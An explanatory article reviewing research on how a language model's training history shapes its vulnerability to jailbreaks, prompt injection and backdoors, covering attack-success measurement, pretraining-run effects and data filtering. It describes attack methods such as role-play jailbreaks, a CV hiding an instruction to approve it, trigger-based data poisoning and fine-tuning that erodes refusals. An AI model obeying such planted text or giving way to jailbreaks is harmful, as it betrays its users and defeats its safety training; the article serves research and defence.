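# How a language model's training history affects how easily it can be manipulated in use

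## How language models are trained, and how they are manipulated afterwards

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers in the network that are set during training. Most models go through several rounds of training, with different data and goals, before they are released to the public. A model's training history is everything that shaped its weights: the data, its order, the random seed, the tuning methods and any other models it learned from.

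People also try to manipulate finished models by writing prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, or by hiding instructions in documents it will read. Some models are easier to manipulate than others, perhaps partly because of how developers trained them. Two models can get the same scores in mathematics and general knowledge, and both can decline an openly dangerous request, while one is much easier to trick. Ordinary tests miss this difference because they don't include the tricks. How much of the difference comes from training history, and from which part?

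### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It adjusts the model's weights to make each actual next token in an enormous body of text more probable. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that the model gains most of its knowledge and general ability at this stage. The result is a base model, which is fluent but not yet suited to any particular job. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as a web page might.

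Olmo 3 is a useful example because its makers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released the data and the intermediate versions as well as the final weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the model went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen to strengthen skills such as code and mathematics, then a shorter stretch of long documents. For the version with 32 billion weights, these stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about 9. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even a base model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before it is trained to be an assistant.

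The later stages of training are called post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with the answer the developer wants. The demonstrations often include refusals of harmful requests. Post-training that teaches a model to refuse such requests is called safety tuning, and it can continue in later stages.

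Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, describes a common method called direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one without using a separate model to score them. Preference tuning normally follows supervised fine-tuning because, according to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the model first needs demonstrations to make useful behaviour available, and preference tuning then re-ranks the behaviours it can already produce. Re-ranking makes the rejected answer less probable but need not remove it, so a jailbreak can work by finding a prompt that makes it probable again.

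In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training raises the average reward. The reward may estimate human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

Training can continue after release. A company may fine-tune a model on its own support tickets or contracts, which changes the same weights its refusals depend on. Researchers found early on that a handful of examples can undo those refusals. Distillation, which can happen at almost any stage, trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. The student's training history therefore indirectly includes the teacher's. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model built to run on personal devices, describes starting post-training from a distilled base model and later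 having the student write text while the teacher supplies target probabilities for every token.

All these stages adjust the same set of weights, but some change more of them than others. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, in which they include preference tuning, left 68.5 to 96 percent unchanged and spread its changes over nearly every layer.

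Many weights appear unchanged after reinforcement learning largely because of rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights receive some push at every step. But the usual 16-bit number format can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size, and most reinforcement learning steps are smaller than that. They also cite an experiment in which training at full 32-bit precision removed the effect. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that rounding exaggerates the pattern but argues that there is also a real bias, because reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that carry most of the pretrained network's structure. Either way, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. It does make it plausible that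 a weakness from pretraining could survive the later stages, which mostly make small adjustments to an existing network.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. For example, a museum's chatbot might be trained never to give away the answer to the museum's treasure hunt. When a visitor asks for the answer, the chatbot refuses. But when the visitor asks for a short play in which two guides discuss the answer, the chatbot writes one that reveals it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, formalise this as transforming a request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the reply fulfils the original request, so a play that left out the answer would count as a failure.

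With prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. This works because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's text as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. Developers can train a model to favour the real instruction, but this does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this kind of attack "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases in which the user types the overriding instruction.

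To create a backdoor, someone adds examples to the training data (data poisoning) that teach the model to behave in a certain way only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the input. For example, if one rare word is always followed by rhyming verse in the poisoned documents, the trained model writes verse when a user includes that word and ordinary prose otherwise. A trigger could also stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and NIST describes backdoors that work as a universal jailbreak.

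Backdoors are also hard to find once planted. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, searched for planted triggers in a small model with full access to its weights. The search found substitute inputs that set off the planted behaviour about 99 percent of the time, but it recovered only about 17 percent of the real triggers, barely above a baseline of 14 percent. An inspector can therefore establish that a backdoor exists without knowing which input an attacker would use.

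### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure susceptibility with the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model does what the attacker wanted. If a tester sends a chatbot 100 disguised requests, once each, and 20 of them work, the rate is 20 percent.

Suppose the tester now tries each request ten times and counts it as a success if any of the ten replies is harmful. If p is the chance of a harmful reply on a single try, the probability of at least one in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Two chatbots with the same 20 percent success rate on single tries can then have very different rates. If a chatbot has a 20 percent chance of replying harmfully to each request, the rate rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If it always replies harmfully to the same 20 requests and never to the other 80, the rate stays at 20 percent however many times the tester tries.

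Comparing attack success rates causes confusion when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The higher score came from picking the best of 392 responses per request, while the lower came from a single response. They also sent requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a setting that makes its replies more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

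Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success, and this judge is often another language model. Judges err, and they can err differently on different models. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate is on average

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks on each of two models succeed half the time. On the first model, the judge catches 76 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failures. On the second, it catches 90 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 30 percent of the failures. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each model, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent, the same figures Chouldechova and colleagues use to show how equally safe systems can appear to differ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that choices about attempts, aggregation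 and evaluation can change the conclusions even within one benchmark. I would therefore trust a comparison of two rates only if the number of tries and the counting rule match, and if someone has checked the judge on each model separately.

### Compliance, manipulation and hidden triggers

A model may have a high attack success rate because it complies with harmful requests whether or not they are disguised, so a high rate alone doesn't show that the model is easy to manipulate.

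Suppose model A complies with 5 percent of harmful requests when they are made plainly and 40 percent when the same requests are placed inside a jailbreak. For model B, the figures are 35 and 45 percent. B has the higher attack success rate, but the jailbreak raised its compliance by only 10 points, compared with 35 for A. B is poorly safety-tuned, while A refuses well until someone manipulates it. A study that reported only the jailbreak results would therefore wrongly suggest that B is easier to manipulate. Subtracting the two rates is a crude measure, though, because a jailbreak can't raise the compliance of a model that already complies with everything.

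Evaluators also need to check that the plain requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an evaluation in which undisguised prompts succeeded between 31 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the model. They read the prompts and found that many were not harmful, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

Prompt injection needs a different baseline, because the planted instruction is often to do something ordinary that no model would refuse, such as approving a CV. The relevant comparison is how often the system approves the same CV with and without the hidden line. For a backdoor, the tester needs to run the same prompts with and without the trigger, and preferably run both versions on an unpoisoned model too, in case the odd word disturbs any model. A backdoored model can do well on both plain requests and jailbreaks. A separate measure is needed to tell whether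 a weakness in the weights and a manipulative input do more damage together than separately.

### Evidence that training history is the cause

To show that a training choice makes models easier to manipulate, a researcher has to change that choice, keep the rest of the training the same, and run the same tests on the resulting models with matching prompts. If an attack is tuned on one model and replayed on another, the result partly measures how well the attack transfers between them.

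Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) come close to this ideal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models pretrained on 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe. A data recipe is a pretraining corpus together with the choices about filtering, deduplication and mixing. They then applied the same safety tuning to each base model in two separate runs, with the training examples in a different order in each, which produced 150 models. They gave every model the same prompts and kept the plain harmful requests separate from the jailbreaks.

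The repeated runs matter because training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and one model may be easier to jailbreak. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the jailbreak success rates ranked them in the opposite order from the full six-model averages in 23.4 percent of comparisons. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical spread between recipes. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the error fell to 1.99 points. If a study trains only one model with each recipe, a three-point gap is weak evidence that the recipes differ.

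Another problem is that each training stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so testing a model that has been through all of them can't show which stage made it easier to manipulate. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is about opinions, but its design could also be used to study manipulation. It compares five training sequences: supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order.

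Such experiments take a lot of computing time, which limits the size of the models. The largest models Chang and colleagues trained had one billion parameters. They note that in an earlier project, each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU hours. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from models far smaller than the ones most people use.

Comparing two commercial models can't isolate the effect of training history, because the models differ in data, size and tuning all at once. Developers also seldom disclose the details. Ettinger and colleagues note that even the leading open-weight models used in reinforcement learning research come without their pretraining data. A difference in how well two products resist manipulation may not come from the weights at all. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining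 safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so a product may block a jailbreak because a separate filter caught it. Each product also usually comes from a single training run, so a difference between two products may be due to chance.

Maloyan, for instance, found that open models were systematically more vulnerable to injection than proprietary ones when judging other models' answers. This finding is useful for choosing a judge, since the buyer of a proprietary model gets whatever protection surrounds it, but developers can't use it to work out which part of the training to change.

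## Weaknesses that come from the pretraining run

Two models pretrained on the same text with different random seeds usually score about the same on general tests, but they can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks even after identical safety tuning. Chang and colleagues compared their 150 models and found that the jailbreaks that worked differed noticeably between two such models, almost as much as when the pretraining text also differed.

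The base models come from DataDecide, a public collection from the Allen Institute for AI, and each was pretrained on 100 billion tokens. Some of the 25 data recipes differ in where the text came from, others in how strictly it was filtered or whether it includes code. The three runs on each recipe differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting weights and the order of the training text. The safety tuning varied only in the order of its examples, so the main distinction between pairs of models is whether they share a pretraining run, only a recipe, or neither.

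### Vulnerability profiles

Chang and colleagues sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each. Another model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that are not refusals, so a model that refuses in 15 of 20 coherent responses has a vulnerability of 0.25. The list of these scores, one per prompt, is the model's vulnerability profile.

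The natural way to compare two profiles is to correlate them. The correlation is close to 1 if the jailbreaks that work best on one model also work best on the other, and close to 0 if one profile doesn't help predict the other. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of a model's vulnerability on a prompt, so even the profiles of two identical models would correlate at less than 1.

To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimate each profile's reliability, which is how well it would correlate with a second profile made from 20 fresh responses by the same model. They split the 20 responses into two halves, correlate the halves, and adjust the result upwards because each half contains only ten responses. If r is the raw correlation between models A and B, and ρ is a profile's reliability, then

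corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B).

For example, among twelve models built with the same recipe, the raw correlation averaged 0.930 for pairs from the same pretraining run and 0.767 for pairs from different runs. The reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953. If both models in a pair have a reliability of 0.945, the corrected correlations are 0.930 / 0.945 = 0.984 and 0.767 / 0.945 = 0.812. Sampling noise accounts for most of the disagreement between models from the same run, but only a small part of the disagreement between models from different runs.

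Across all 25 recipes, the corrected correlation averaged 0.984 for models that share a pretraining run, 0.811 for models that share only a recipe, and 0.779 for models that share neither. Changing the run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in every recipe. These results contradicted Chang and colleagues' prediction that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

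Some of the 0.811 correlation reflects agreement that any two of these models would show, because they all tend to refuse the bluntest requests and give in to the strongest jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues removed this shared agreement using 1,212 prompts that combine 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. A template is reusable text, such as the set-up for a role-play, that can be wrapped around many different requests. They estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects from the profiles, leaving only what was specific to each combination of template and request. On this remainder, models from the same run still correlated at 0.946, compared with 0.421 for models from different runs on the same recipe and 0.365 for models from different recipes.

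The profiles are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues compared one model's profile with those of models from all 75 runs. The most similar profile came from the right run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used a random set of only 50 prompts. Identifying the right recipe was much harder. For models from runs left out of the reference profiles, they got 24 of 50 right. That is far better than the one in 25 expected from guessing, but it shows that the data affects the profile only weakly.

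### How often jailbreaks work

The data recipe matters more than the pretraining run for how often jailbreaks succeed. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's vulnerability over all the jailbreak prompts. The recipe explained 49 percent of the variance in these averages, the pretraining run 32 percent, and the order of the post-training examples 19 percent.

This is compatible with the recipe having little effect on which jailbreaks work, because a correlation does not depend on the models' average compliance rates. Suppose model A complies with three jailbreaks 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time, and model B complies 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time. B is more vulnerable on average, but the correlation between them is 1 because the same jailbreaks work best on both. A model C with rates of 60, 40 and 20 percent would have the same average as A, but their correlation would be −1.

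Changing the recipe raises or lowers vulnerability across many prompts at once. Changing the pretraining run makes the model somewhat weaker on some prompts and somewhat stronger on others, and these changes largely cancel out in the average.

The effects on the average are also small. By the judge's count, typical differences are about 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs on the same recipe and 2.1 between post-training seeds. The recipe accounts for about half the variance, even though 3.5 is not much larger than 2.7, because variance uses the squares of these numbers.

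I wouldn't put much weight on the exact shares. With only 25 recipes, the 95 percent interval for the recipe's share runs from 12 to 70 percent. When a different judge, Qwen3Guard, labelled the same responses, the recipe explained 23 percent of the variance and the run 49 percent. But with both judges, the run mattered most for which jailbreaks work. On harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too much, the run explained 72 percent of the variance in how often models answered.

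### Repeating a run from the same seed

To test whether the seed determines which jailbreaks will work, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the DataDecide pretraining runs twice with the same seed, so both reruns began with the same weights and used the same data in the same order.

After post-training, models from the three runs with the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844. With the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a single run. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a run did.

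The runs diverge because graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order, so rounding gives slightly different results. In a short test, the weights of two runs from the same seed differed by a few parts per million after the first training step. These differences grew over a full run of 69,369 steps. By the end, the first rerun's weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

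Chang and colleagues also trained one run that shared only the original's starting weights and another that shared only its data order. Sharing just one of these did not make the profiles detectably more alike. Reusing a seed therefore won't reproduce the same weaknesses unless the hardware and software also repeat every calculation exactly.

Earlier research linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The further a prompt pushes the activations in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. When Chang and colleagues pushed one model's activations two standard deviations towards refusal on every prompt, its average vulnerability fell from 0.48 to 0.21. Pushing them equally far away from refusal raised the vulnerability to 0.74.

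They then took pairs of models from different runs and, for each prompt, changed this one value in one model to match the other's. Across twelve such tests, the change closed 49 percent of the gap in correlation between pairs from different runs and pairs from the same run. Using values from the wrong prompts made the profiles less alike. For the one recipe they tested, about half of the difference between runs therefore seems to come from which prompts push a model towards refusal, and the other half remains unexplained.

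Spotting these weaknesses before spending money on post-training would be useful. Chang and colleagues tried to predict them from the base models, but the predictions did not meet the thresholds the team had set in advance.

### What testing one model can miss

Safety testers often want to know which attack is the most dangerous. Chang and colleagues found that the best of the 91 templates on one model was also the best on another model from the same pretraining run in 67 percent of pairs. For models from different runs on the same recipe, this fell to 27 percent. Even large leads could disappear, and other comparisons followed the same pattern:

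| What the two models share | Jailbreaks that reliably break one model and also reliably break the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points between two templates that reverse on the other model | Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 75.0% | 2.2% | 99.4% |
| Only the data recipe | 60.9% | 25.3% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 26.6% | 91.9% |

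Here, a jailbreak reliably breaks a model if it works at least nine times in ten.

According to the last column, an attacker who collects the most effective prompts on one model can use them on a model from another run and lose only about 7 percent of their success. The differences between runs are a bigger problem for a developer who pretrains a new model on the same data and relies on the old test results. Most of the strong attacks will still work, but the ranking may have changed, and some jailbreaks that used to fail may now succeed, so the new model needs its own tests.

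The differences also matter to researchers who want to know which pretraining data makes models safer. Comparing one model per recipe puts the recipes in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, mostly when the recipes are nearly equal. The order was wrong 45 percent of the time when the recipes' six-model averages were less than one point apart, but less than 1 percent of the time when the averages were at least eight points apart.

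Repeating only the post-training reduces the standard error of a recipe's average vulnerability less than repeating the pretraining does. With one base model and four post-training seeds, the standard error was 2.93 points. With two base models and one seed each, it was 2.43 points, though the uncertainty ranges of these estimates overlap. But each new pretraining run took about 745 GPU hours, compared with about 30 for post-training a model. Getting the standard error down to one point would take around twelve pretraining runs per recipe.

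A developer could also try to use the differences between pretraining runs as a defence, by running two models and refusing whenever either refuses. Combining models from two different runs reduced the share of reliable jailbreaks 1.28 times as much as combining two models from the same run, with almost no difference in how often the system refused harmless prompts. Chang and colleagues had predicted a larger factor of 1.5, and running two models costs more than running one.

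### Errors by the judge

Based on WildGuard's labels, the average vulnerability of the 150 models was 0.528. Two of the researchers checked a sample of those labels by hand, and the corrected figure was 0.278. WildGuard identified about 98 percent of the responses that weren't refusals, but only about 53 percent of the responses it flagged were actually non-refusals. The raw rates therefore make the models look almost twice as easy to jailbreak as they are.

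These errors could also have distorted the correlations. Two models from the same run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would make the models look more alike than they are. To check this, the two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. In their labels, models from the same run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479. Both figures are low partly because they are based on only three responses per prompt and are not corrected for noise.

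The gap of 0.156 shows that the judge didn't create the whole effect. But its 95 percent interval runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the human labels are much stronger evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

### Changing the safety data

All the main comparisons kept the safety data fixed. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number of examples from other public datasets and left preference tuning unchanged. Among models trained with the new examples, sharing a pretraining run mattered about as much as before.

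However, changing the safety data altered which jailbreaks worked more than changing the pretraining run did. The correlation was only 0.558 between models from the same run with different safety data, compared with 0.814 between models from different runs with the same safety data. Changing the safety data also cut the main recipe's average vulnerability, as scored by the judge, from 0.49 to 0.25, a far larger change than the typical difference between recipes.

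Most of the disagreement came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a dataset whose training examples were part of the original safety data but not the replacement. Across the two sets of safety data, models from the same run correlated at only 0.390 on those prompts, compared with 0.821 on jailbreaks built from human-written templates. One plausible explanation is that safety examples mainly change a model's response to attacks that resemble them, and the pretraining run has more influence elsewhere.

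Pretraining can also affect how well refusals survive later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made copies of a partly trained model and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, a copy that finished on ordinary web text and one that finished on safety-related text refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. Identical preference tuning then lowered refusal by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 points in the safety-text copy. The tests used plain requests rather than jailbreaks, but they show that models with similar refusal rates after one stage of training can respond differently to the next.

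### Evidence from larger models

Chang and colleagues found the same gap between runs in smaller models. Sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters and by 0.211 in models with 300 million, compared with 0.171 in one-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe.

The gap in harmful responses grew with model size, from 0.064 at 150 million parameters to 0.165 at one billion, although the effect appeared to shrink when measured by failures to refuse. Because the trend depends on the measure, it doesn't show what happens in models a hundred times larger. All the models also come from one family, with the same basic design and similar post-training.

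Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on models of the size people normally use. The closest evidence comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), which tested whether models that represent text in similar ways are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The study used 10,329 jailbreak prompts and 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

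To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 ordinary prompts and recorded which prompts had the most similar internal representations. They counted two models as similar if both grouped the prompts in similar ways. For each pair of models, they then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The predictions were never poor for highly similar models, but they were sometimes good for dissimilar ones too. Similarity and prediction quality were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

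This fits the idea that jailbreaks exploit something in a model's internal representations, and suggests that such shared weaknesses persist in larger models. But only six of the 20 models had at least 14 billion parameters, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Similar models may also share a developer, pretraining data and safety tuning. We can't tell how much each of these contributes without repeated pretraining runs.

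A pretraining run can also affect models other than the one it first produced, because many companies fine-tune public models instead of pretraining their own. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that adversarial prompts developed on a public model transfer best to models fine-tuned from it. A company that builds on a public model should therefore assume that attackers can develop prompts on that model, even if the company keeps its own version private.

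## What removing or rewriting harmful pretraining text does to robustness

Developers can choose what text a model is pretrained on, and an obvious precaution is to remove the harmful parts. The results look contradictory. Filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so well that it is hard to restore with further training. But models pretrained only on clean text are sometimes easier to manipulate than models pretrained on ordinary web text.

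Part of the explanation is that a model can be called safe either because it lacks the knowledge to help with a harmful request or because it has that knowledge but refuses. Filtering is much better at producing the first kind of model than the second.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The models' training data contained different amounts of text about dual-use biology, meaning research that could aid both medicine and weapons-making.

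To find this text, the team had a language model extract technical terms from relevant papers to build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A strong filter removed documents containing at least two of them, which were about 8 percent of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9 percent in the final stage, which used more scientific and instructional text. A weaker filter treated the main data the same way but passed flagged documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which judged about half of them safe to keep. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

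The team then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related topics that are not dangerous. Such tests can overstate knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The team dropped every question that three other models could all answer correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered models scored 34 or 35 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent. On a harder version that didn't show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely changed scores on unrelated subjects.

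Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged.

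O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, so they expect getting good training data to be harder than running more steps.

### How easily the knowledge comes back

The cause of this resistance is now in dispute. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the difference in relearning speed depends on the numerical form of the weights and may have little to do with the missing text. Their objection doesn't affect the finding that the filtered models knew less to begin with.

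Filtering also looks weaker by another measure. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of a pretraining corpus. A filtered model with one billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. One likely reason for the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is that a model can learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer expert questions about them.

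Glarou and Jaggi then combined filtering with suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made that text less predictable to the model. The one-billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage over filtering grew with model size, from a factor of three at 113 million parameters. An established method for removing knowledge after pretraining raised the number of tokens needed only to 150,000. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model.

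O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false facts by mixing deliberately wrong biology documents into the last stage of training, but found no convincing improvement over filtering. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Users can give a filtered model the missing facts in the prompt, without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so an assistant that can search the web may find what its developers filtered out. Models with circuit breaking did not do well even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

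### Missing knowledge and learned refusal

The museum chatbot from the earlier example should never reveal the answer to a treasure hunt. If the answer was never in its training data, a visitor can't get it by asking for a play about two guides. If the chatbot knows the answer and has only learned to refuse, the play might work. But if a visitor pastes the museum's answer sheet into the conversation, the chatbot trained without the answer has no learned refusal to stop it from reading the answer out.

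O'Brien and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why filtering works only in some cases. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A propensity, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise facts. A model can learn to follow instructions from harmless examples and then follow harmful instructions too.

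They tested this idea on two models from an earlier project, one pretrained on ordinary web text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and were instruction-tuned. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. This fits the distinction, although two small models are too few to establish a general rule.

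### Adding toxic text on purpose

Some researchers instead think clean models are weak because a model must understand harm to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept the amount of clean web text fixed and added toxic posts from the forum 4chan, varying their share of the pretraining data from 0 to 25 percent. They trained two one-billion-parameter models at each level.

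Their reasoning starts with how a network stores concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, but there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the team added more examples of it.

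If toxicity is rare in the training data, the direction that represents it in the model's activations may overlap with the directions of unrelated concepts. Developers can reduce toxic output by steering, which means pushing the activations away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. If the directions overlap, the same push also disturbs other things the model is doing.

The results for toxicity support this account. Without steering, adding 10 percent toxic data raised the average toxicity of the model's text from 41 to 50 on a 100-point scale. With weak steering, the score was 16 for the model that had seen toxic data and 36 for the clean one. The model that had seen toxic data still scored lower (8 against 20) when the team used different steering strengths that left the two models about equally good at predicting ordinary text. Preference tuning also worked better after toxic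 pretraining (27 against 39), but supervised fine-tuning worked only slightly better (38 against 39). Beyond 10 percent toxic data, toxicity under steering began to rise again.

The evidence on jailbreaks is much weaker. Li, Chen and colleagues used an automated attack called GCG, which uses a model's weights to search for text that makes it comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 82 percent of requests to the model trained with toxic data and 80 percent of requests to the clean model. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5 and 46 percent. Each rate comes from 200 requests, so the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about five points and could easily be chance. Strong steering also damaged general text prediction more in the toxic-data model, which might have made some of that model's answers too poor to count as successful attacks.

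### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the subject matter and change how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this for 1.7-billion-parameter models, which O'Brien and colleagues later retested. They used classifiers to score web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then treated each document according to its score.

A language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3, keeping the information and explaining why the subject was sensitive. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the pictures show and why people did such things. Other documents became lectures or podcasts.

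The team turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into refusal examples, which are dialogues where one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They varied the speakers' names and jobs so that the lesson wouldn't depend on the words "user" and "assistant". They also turned the dialogues into articles about the moral issues involved, and they call these articles "moral education".

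The last method inserted a warning tag, a special token that appears only in harmful passages, at random positions making up 5 percent of the passage. This teaches the model to predict the tag when text is harmful. When the model answers a user, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

All the models then received the same instruction tuning, including safety examples, after which nearly all of them refused the test requests. The differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, harmless material that can still weaken refusals:

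| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| With refusal examples as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Adding warning tags to pretraining lowered the rate to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent with tags only in instruction tuning.

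Maini and colleagues conclude from the second row that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. But the rise is only five points, which could come from chance differences between pretraining runs. The fall from 38.8 to 20.0 percent is harder to attribute to chance. The tests mostly used openly harmful requests, so they show how well refusals survive further training but are weaker evidence about disguised requests.

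### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same methods to study timing. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the rewritten documents and refusal examples after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens. They ran the experiment both with and without warning tags. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

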